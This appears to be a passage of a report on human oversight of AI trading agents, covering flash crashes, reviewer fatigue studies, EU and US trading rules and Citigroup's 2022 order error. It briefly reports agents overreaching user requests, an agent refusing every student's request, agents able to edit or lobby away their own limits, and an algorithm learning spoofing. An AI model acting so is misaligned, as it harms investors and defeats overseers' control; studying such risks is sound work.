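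There is little doubt about how fast these moves are, but it is disputed whether machines alone cause them. Golub and colleagues blame market rules. The rules protected only the best price on each exchange, and a special type of order let a trader take those prices and then keep trading at all the worse prices on a single exchange, even if better offers remained elsewhere. About 68% of the events they studied began this way.

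In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) examined whether one large order or many small ones had moved the price. They found 5,529 mini flash crashes in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%, and in 40 to 45%, a single order was enough to produce the whole 0.8% move. A person could have placed such an order. However, the data recorded times only to the second, so the researchers assumed that trades within each second were evenly spaced.

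Newer work with better timestamps also suggests that the events are not a chain reaction among machines. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Some of the stocks differed between the two years, and 492 of the 2021 events fell on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back. Without that day, the 2021 total is still 969.

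Henrichs and colleagues attribute many of the events to a shortage of orders waiting in the market, which often arises because traders have just cancelled theirs. A modest order can then move the price a long way, whoever sent it. The researchers did not have full records of the waiting orders, and they do not rule out other causes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, may still make the shocks worse. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that these traders trigger the shocks, but found that they add to them by trading in the same direction. An FCA study of UK shares in 2014 and 2015 points to firms that mainly trade for clients, sometimes with similar technology. Desagre and colleagues also show that the results depend critically on the method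 used to pick out events, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these counts.

For human control, how long a price move lasts matters more than what caused it. The fund manager cannot interrupt a 400-millisecond price drop, even if another person's order started it, and she cannot count on the price recovering. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the moves had almost completely reversed after one trade, but about 30% had reversed by less than a fifth after many more trades. If her agent sells at the bottom, the sale stands even if the price recovers. She can protect herself only in advance, for example by setting a minimum price on each order.

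### Three speeds

It helps to distinguish how fast single actions happen, how fast harm builds up, and how fast an error spreads to others.

Single actions leave the least time to intervene. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second on average. An agent built on a large language model may take seconds or minutes per step, as the agents in the radio test did, but it can also start an ordinary program that trades as fast as Knight's. Any check on individual orders at that speed has to be automatic.

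Harm can build up far more slowly, which may give a person time to step in. Knight's losses took 45 minutes to reach their full size. A slow agent can still do a lot of damage if nobody notices, because exposure depends on the delay before someone intervenes as much as on how fast the harm builds up. The pattern in the correspondence agent's refusals took a week to show, and OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic they had seen in May.

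An error spreads when other people or programs act on its effects. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors bought and sold at those prices, and stopping the router could not give them their money back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that, for AI in general, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave earlier consequences in place.

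Errors spread at very different speeds. Braun and colleagues found eight sudden price drops in the shares of six energy companies within one second in December 2008. They do not show that one drop caused another, and in most cases only one event occurred in a given second. In the flash crash of May 2010, much of the US stock market fell within minutes. If the fund manager's agent pushes a price down and other firms' programs start selling in response, she can halt her own agent but not theirs. To prevent their selling, she would have to stop her agent before they react, which may be long before her own losses look serious.

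## Do people who approve or watch automated actions catch the errors?

A person with enough time to intervene must still notice that something is wrong. In experiments, people who approve or watch automated actions miss many errors, and sometimes most. The evidence on AI agents comes mainly from programming and office work, so it is only a rough guide to how well people would oversee agents on a trading desk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most work on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial tasks or is largely conceptual.

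### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2023 study that tested for this bias by having 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Someone overseeing a trading agent is often in a weaker position than these radiologists, who had the image in front of them, were trained to read it unaided, and received only advice from the system.

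Asking the agent to explain itself can make the reviewer's decisions worse. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The fund manager would run the same risk if her agent attached a plausible reason to every order.

### Declining attention

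People who supervise automation also pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, a decline that EDPS calls well documented. Its examples include the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who supervised an AI agent that writes and edits software. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five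 out of five.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, though it remained statistically significant after correcting for task difficulty. A trading agent might work correctly for weeks between failures, so its supervisors' extra care could fade before the next one.

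Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. The feedback may explain the improvement, or it may have come from practice.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to give each request less thought as requests pile up. In the largest experiment on it, which Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.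 An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. If a person had reviewed every command the check allowed, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic produced these figures itself and published them to justify making the automated check the default in its product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more requests. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

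An independent study had somewhat better results. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send the file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier.

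With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With the best display, which showed the user's original instruction and a sentence on the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the study could not establish that the best display was better than a plain log of the same facts. Median review time also rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. People probably look harder when they know that many requests are bad than when they see one bad request in a thousand, so these results may overstate how well reviewers catch unsafe requests.

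Some bad approvals result from automatic settings or uninformative prompts rather than tired reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. Of these 105, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals by software practitioners may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Habit and pressure also exist on trading desks, where a Citigroup trader overrode warnings about a mistaken order in 2022.

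Supervision helps with some tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents operating websites, some of which had manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, mostly because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But their attention narrowed, and eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which often made them miss actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites several systems in which people and agents together outperformed fully autonomous agents.

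### How users supervise agents in practice

The best data on everyday supervision also comes from Anthropic and covers mainly its own coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares new users of Claude Code with experienced ones:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
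| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it, lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rise in interruptions shows that some people are paying attention, but not that they catch the errors. In a sample of interruptions, users most often wanted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

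Anthropic also studied actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high.

By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests are probably safe, so that rate alone does not prove that users are careless. More worryingly, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In October, Anthropic said that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so fewer users will approve each action.

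### Fifty reviewers for fifty agents

Suppose a firm runs 50 agents, each taking 120 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action:

> 50 agents × 120 actions × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours of review for every hour of work

The firm would need 50 full-time reviewers, one per agent, before allowing for breaks. People in Hossain and colleagues' study spent 16 seconds on an ordinary prompt and approved more than half of the unsafe requests. At that pace, 27 reviewers would be enough. With the best display, the firm would need 55.

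EDPS also discusses the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first person's decision. If each reviewer independently approved 55% of unsafe requests, both would approve only 30%. But the firm would need twice as many reviewers, and a prompt that hides the problem would probably mislead both.

A single reviewer can handle 2% of the actions, which is 120 of the 6,000 taken each hour. Suppose 1% of all actions are wrong, or 60 an hour, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors they see. The number missed then depends on how the firm chooses what to review:

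| Actions reviewed | Reviewers | Errors seen | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 2%, chosen perfectly | 1 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 2%, containing two-thirds of the errors | 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 2%, chosen at random | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 59 |

Flagging two-thirds of the errors would be impressive for software that may flag only one action in 50, but it would still double the number missed compared with full review. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an error costs. If each error costs $100, the 15 extra errors cost $1,500 an hour, probably less than the wages of 49 more reviewers. If each costs $1,000, they cost $15,000 an hour, and the firm might do better to hire the reviewers or run fewer agents.

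The catch rate of three-quarters is also generous. If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, the firm would miss about 52 of the 60 errors even with all 50 people at work. Software that selects actions for review also tends to miss the same kind of error every time. If it picks out actions that look unusual, it will miss the correspondence agent that declines every student's request and gives an ordinary reason each time.

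### What EU law asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
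- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A separate article tells deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

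Most trading and payment agents seem to fall outside Article 14. The financial uses listed in Annex III are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Trading and payments are not listed, so the fund manager's selling agent is not covered. A shopping agent's provider could still come under Article 14 if the agent also decided whether a customer may pay in instalments, since that involves judging creditworthiness. Some agents on computer networks could also be covered, because Annex III includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure.

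Even where Article 14 applies, it requires that the overseer be able to act but sets no minimum share of errors to catch. Anthropic's testers could refuse a dangerous command with a click, but about 86% of them did not. Knowing a system's limits is not enough either. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the checks proved little and still missed most of the silent defects.

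EDPS's paper, which offers no legal interpretation, sets out four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier research. An overseer needs the means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 mainly addresses the first two, and deployers' duty to give overseers authority helps with the third.

The fourth is the hardest to secure by law. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but many sent them out without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. EDPS also describes experiments in hiring and lending in which 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. The head of trading who let a faulty agent run because of his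 bonus also had an incentive not to intervene. EDPS warns against blaming overseers for failures they had no real means to prevent.

### Is the human in the loop an illusion?

*Illusion of Control* argues that human oversight is often an illusion in fast finance. AI-driven markets outpace human thought and attention, so a human in the loop reassures regulators and firms without giving them control. The paper proposes automatic controls, including circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, limits on models before they run, and agents that monitor themselves. People would handle only the ambiguous cases. Nguyen's opinion piece on AI in general, *Who May Command?* (2026), describes the same false comfort.

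The argument is largely right about approving individual actions. A reviewer who needs 16 seconds cannot approve orders one by one in a market that moves in milliseconds, and the experiments suggest that she would miss many errors even if she had enough time. But "illusion" is too strong a word for slower work. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with an ordinary prompt still stopped 45% of unsafe requests, which is worth having if nothing better is available.

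*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because nobody can list or test in advance everything a flexible agent may do, and reviewing finished work misses errors. Defenders of human oversight therefore propose giving people jobs they do better, namely setting limits, handling exceptions and reviewing samples. The evidence for this is mixed.

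In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The group that set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that reviewed every action, and 14.5 points less than the group that relied on the automated reviewer.

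The rule-setters mostly avoided setting limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to them later. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group at the time. Yan's study is therefore weak evidence against firm limits, but fairly good evidence that ordinary users will not set them without help. Similarly, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for commands, and Anthropic regards many of these permissions as practically equivalent to allowing everything.

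A trading firm can do better because it employs people to set limits and can forbid the trader to change them. People may also judge plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, although many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than errors.

**Handling exceptions.** In the coding study, people readily noticed defects once a check had failed, which supports giving them this role. But they need something to alert them, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will recognise an unusual situation and hand over control. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also pointed out in 1983 that a person who handles only exceptions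 gets the hardest cases with the least practice.

**Reviewing samples.** The EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions to review, but notes that the harm may already have happened by the time someone reviews them. Sampling still helps to find patterns and improve the limits, especially if the firm samples high-risk decisions more heavily and picks some at random to catch what its selection software misses.

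A firm can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and then tell the screener whether she caught them. A trading firm could do the same with fake orders that never reach the market. This would give reviewers a reason to stay alert, and the firm would learn its own catch rate instead of relying on one from a study of programmers.

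## What do trading rules require of a firm?

The law already requires trading firms to set limits that their traders cannot change. Regulators wrote rules for trading programs well before anyone built agents on language models, and these rules are probably the oldest working body of law on controlling machines that act faster than the people responsible for them. The most detailed set is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. UK firms work under similar rules, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

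RTS 6 applies to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading, even if a human approves each order. In a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, ESMA (2026) explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, other than where to send it. If the fund manager approved each of her agent's 200 orders, this would still be algorithmic trading because the agent chose their size and timing. An agent that only tells her about an opportunity falls outside the rules, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. The boundary is unclear, though, because ESMA also counts machine-learning strategies that influence the details of an order without executing it.

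### One order under RTS 6

Suppose the fund manager's company is an investment firm with its own connection to the exchange. Before her agent may trade live, the company must test it in a separate environment. Under RTS 6, the company's methods must ensure that the agent does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that the company can switch it off in those conditions if necessary. Another test checks that the agent communicates properly with the exchange's systems.

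A person designated by senior management must then authorise the launch and every substantial update, and may refuse. The firm must record each material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. It must also set limits in advance on how many different shares the agent trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many exchanges it uses.

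Once the agent is live, each order has to pass automatic pre-trade controls. RTS 6 names the types of control but leaves the numbers to the firm, so the settings below are invented:

| Control | What it stops | Possible setting for the selling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | No sale more than 2% below the last price |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much | $50,000 |
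| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | 1,000 shares |
| Message limit | Too many new orders, changes and cancellations | 10 a minute |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that repeats too often | Switches off after 250 orders |

After the throttle switches the system off, only a designated employee may switch it on again. If a control blocks an order, the firm may override the control only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for that specific trade. The risk management function must check the override and a designated person must authorise it.

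Limits on single orders can miss a large mistake made up of many small orders. If the agent got stuck in a loop and kept selling 500 shares at a time, every order would be within the 1,000-share limit. The throttle in the table would stop it only after 125,000 shares, which is 25,000 more than the fund manager wanted to sell. ESMA therefore expects firms to also check the original order and the running total of the small orders, which would stop the loop at 100,000 shares.

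While the agent trades, the trader in charge of it and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. RTS 6 sets no fixed deadline for the human response, which must come "as soon as possible". In the earlier example of $36 million of exposure, the alert also came after five seconds, and most of the delay was the time the person took to decide.

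Under ESMA's reading of independence, the company whose agent had the out-of-date price feed could not use its head of trading, whose bonus depended on the sale, as the independent monitor. ESMA does not regard the head of a desk as independent of its traders. The engineer who noticed the fault would not qualify either, because in ESMA's view an IT function lacks the powers to challenge a trader. The company would need a third person who has those powers and takes no part in the trading.

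### One decision to withdraw every order

The firm must have a kill function that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges it uses, if something goes wrong. To use the kill function selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine kill switches and procedures to suit its systems, instead of having a single button for all of them. However, a single decision must be able to result in the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. A firm with six trading systems can therefore have six switches, but it would struggle to meet this standard if six managers had to agree before anyone used them.

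Cancelling an agent's open orders may not stop it from sending new ones, so RTS 6 separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system without causing disorder. The firm also needs a policy on when to use the kill function. Such a policy might have helped the staff at Knight Capital. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the function or be able to reach someone who does.

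Every year the firm must assess its own systems, controls and governance. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit reviews it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months. This test measures only capacity, so a firm could pass it with an agent that consistently makes bad decisions.

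RTS 6 does not require firms to send the report to their supervisor automatically. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) announced in April that it would request reports from a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026 (AFM, *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified*, 2026). Firms that expect an outsider to read their report have more reason to write it honestly.

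### Who may change the limits?

Many investors reach an exchange through a broker's connection. They may want looser limits than the broker does, because the broker is responsible to the exchange for their trades. Some U.S. brokers used to let clients send orders under the broker's name without going through the broker's checks. The SEC ended this practice with its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which it adopted in 2010 and first enforced against Knight.

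The rule requires a broker to maintain controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, though a narrow exception lets it assign some regulatory checks by contract to a client that is itself a broker. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

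EU law has a similar arrangement. Under RTS 6, a client's orders must pass through the broker's pre-trade controls, whatever checks the client has already made, and only the broker may set or change the limits. The clearest difference is that senior management approves the annual report in the EU, while in the US one named person, the chief executive, certifies the controls. The US certificate fits the idea of a named owner well, but signing it once a year does not put the chief executive in a position to stop an order.

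Exclusive control is especially useful with AI agents. Some agents can write programs and change settings, so a limit inside the agent's own software may not restrain it. A broker's limit applies even if the agent has persuaded its owner to loosen every other limit. ESMA recommends writing hard limits into the algorithm where possible. That makes sense for a fixed program, but if an agent can edit code, the limit should also be kept where the agent has no permission to change it.

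A firm that buys its agent from a supplier remains fully responsible for following the rules. ESMA says the contract should let the firm monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help. The firm must also understand the algorithm well enough to oversee it. This is a demanding standard because most firms know little about their suppliers' AI systems.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

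Pre-trade controls can be hard or soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and nobody at the trading desk can override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can then override it. ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. It does not count a block as hard if a trader can get round it by splitting the order into smaller pieces.

An error at Citigroup's London trading business tested both kinds on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth several thousand dollars, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, over 7,000 times the intended size.

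The trader checked the total, but looked at a field that relied on an unavailable data feed. Because it had no price, the system used minus one, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were about soft blocks and some were about hard blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. A final window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

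The orders went to an ordinary execution algorithm, with no AI agent involved. It began selling in small pieces over the day, exactly as instructed. This is what happened to the basket, in rounded figures:

| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| Trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| Execution system did not accept | $7 billion |
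| Automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Orders without a suspension at the time of cancellation | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold | $1.4 billion |

Only the hard blocks stopped any of the basket, and they stopped more than half of it. Their limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares applied to each stock separately, and there was no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and it would have cancelled the entire London basket. The $100 million soft limit on the basket did trigger, but its message showed the value as unavailable.

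Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

The people assigned to monitor the trading did no better than the soft blocks. The usual team was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, and did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup's own orders. Another team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

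The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07 on a separate risk screen and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30. Citigroup had sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so it may have sold roughly $350 million in those last three and a half minutes. The episode cost the bank $48 million and coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares within five minutes, measured from the previous close. The damage would probably have been far greater if the algorithm had not been spreading the sale over the whole day.

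The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of UK banks and large investment firms, fined it £33,880,000. Each regulator reduced its fine by 30% because Citigroup settled. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

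According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the regulator had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls in the preceding years. In a smaller incident in 2018, one half of a paired trade failed and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. At the time, its monitoring software did not rank alerts by size or link related orders, so staff worked through the alerts one by one. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but not the flow of orders between them. An AI agent that moves between a news feed, an execution algorithm and a brokerage account also needs testing across all of them.

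After the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion hard limit on baskets and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would have prevented the mistake of 2 May. But $4 billion is almost 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so the basket limit alone would not stop a trader from entering $3 billion by mistake. A desk that handles large baskets can hardly set the limit at $58 million, so other controls or people will have to catch smaller mistakes.

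Soft blocks would need to change if an AI agent took the trader's place. A soft block is useful only if whoever receives it stops to think. An agent could acknowledge 711 warnings instantly and might treat them as just another step in completing the sale. The firm could instead send soft warnings to a person and hold the order until that person responds. If it can't spare a person, it should probably turn the most important soft blocks into hard ones.

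### What do supervisors say about AI?

Neither RTS 6 nor the EU directive behind it mentions AI. In its February briefing, ESMA applies the existing duties to AI, saying that firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. They should also consider AI when setting pre-trade controls, since models that generate trading signals, such as those using reinforcement learning or generative AI, may not always give the same answer to the same input.

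This advice covers a common arrangement in which an AI model forecasts prices and an ordinary algorithm places the orders. If the model's signal can suddenly change from "buy a little" to "sell everything", the firm has to set its limits for the whole range of possible signals. A limit based only on last year's signals would be too generous or too tight as soon as the model behaved differently.

AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026), an exploratory report, deals with agents more directly. It calls on supervisors to set clear standards of accountability before firms deploy trading agents at scale. Under its proposals, every agent that can submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any further agents it creates should inherit its regulatory status.

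The proposal would prevent a firm from disowning an order because it came from an agent that another agent had created. The sponsor may be a company, so the proposal would not always identify a person who can stop the agent. A trading firm could meet the AFM's standard by naming itself, but it would still have to decide which employees may switch the agent off. The AFM also warns that agents trading directly with one another could amount to an unauthorised exchange, although it presents this as a hypothetical risk.

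### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Order limits and the kill function suit AI agents because they work the same way whatever produced the order. Both require only that orders pass through systems the firm controls.

An agent that takes instructions in ordinary words is harder to test than an execution algorithm. A firm can run an execution algorithm through old market data and check that it sends the orders its programmers intended. For the agent, the firm has no complete list of intended orders to check against, and the agent may respond differently when the same situation recurs. The firm can still test that the agent stays within its limits, and it can run many scenarios several times to see how much the results vary. But it will struggle to show that the agent never behaves in an unintended manner, as RTS 6 requires.

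RTS 6 also assumes that the system in use is the one the firm tested. The firm must test again after any material change, which ESMA defines broadly as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing a data feed or an outside supplier. For an AI agent, the definition could also cover a new version of the underlying model, a reworded instruction or a new tool. A firm that retested the agent and sought a new authorisation for each of these changes might never finish, but if it ignored them, the agent in use would soon differ from the one the designated person had signed off.

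ESMA warns that many small changes can add up to a material one. Suppose a firm treats any change of more than 5% in the agent's average order size as material, and nightly retraining increases that size by 0.5%. No single night reaches the threshold:

> after 10 nights: 1.005¹⁰ ≈ 1.051, or 5.1% larger
>
> after 60 nights: 1.005⁶⁰ ≈ 1.35, or 35% larger

Suppose an agent changes slightly every night, and after ten nights the changes add up to enough to require a retest. The firm will catch this if it compares each version with the last one someone approved, but not if it compares each version only with the previous night's. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, similarly advises firms to assess the cumulative effect of changes. The firm also has to measure the right thing, because an agent's timing can get much worse while its average order size stays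 the same.

An agent can also change without anyone modifying it. The AFM points out that a self-learning algorithm may drift because of new data or market reactions. An agent with a memory could drift after every trade. A rule that relies on someone reporting a change will miss such drift, so the firm would also need to repeat its tests on a schedule. The AFM also wants firms to keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the model's objective, and human interventions, which would at least let an investigator identify which version of the agent sent an order.

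### Small orders with a bad purpose

Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this duty that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. CMS observes that many AI tools may not meet this standard. An agent can easily write a plausible explanation of why it sold, but that explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

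Even counting an agent's strategies is difficult. ESMA wants each trading strategy to be testable and distinguishable from the others, and it criticises both firms that lump many together and firms that claim to have thousands. An agent told to sell by the close might time its orders to match the usual pattern of trading volume on Monday, then write its own selling program on Tuesday. The firm could call this one strategy, because the goal is the same, or two, because the orders follow different logic. If there are two, the agent used a strategy on Tuesday that nobody had tested or approved.

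Explanations of an agent's orders matter even when its limits are tight, because limits on size and price do not detect manipulation. Explanations arguably matter little for honest mistakes, since a firm that can lose at most $2 million may not care much why the agent chose a particular order. The AFM gives the example of a selling algorithm that learns to get a better price by first placing buy orders it does not intend to complete. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, and the algorithm can learn it by trial and error without anyone telling it to deceive.

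Each of those buy orders could be small, reasonably priced and within the message limit. Someone has to look at the pattern of orders and ask what they were for to recognise the manipulation. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for this purpose, but its alerts may arrive at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of the next trading day if the process is partly manual. By then the fund manager's agent would have finished selling, and other investors would have paid prices its false orders had helped set.

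## How can trading be stopped when many agents err together?

A firm's limits and kill function act only on that firm's own orders. If twenty firms run agents that respond to bad news in the same way, each agent can stay within its firm's limits while together they push the market down. Economists call this herding, whether traders copy one another or react to the same signal. AI agents may be prone to it because many of them run on the same few models. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gives this concern as a reason for its research in *Project Logos* (2026).

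### When separate sales become one

Suppose twenty funds hold the same basket of large US shares. Each fund's agent sells $50 million of the basket for every 1% the price falls, and proportionally less for smaller falls. Each $50 million sale lowers the price by 0.1%. Then bad news lowers the price by 1%.

If only one fund used such an agent, it would sell $50 million and the price would fall by another 0.1%. The agent would respond to that with a sale of $5 million, and the selling would soon die out. With twenty agents, the first three rounds look like this, with all falls measured against the starting price:

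| Round | Each agent sells | All twenty sell | Further fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | $50 million | $1 billion | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | $100 million | $2 billion | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | $200 million | $4 billion | 8% | 15% |

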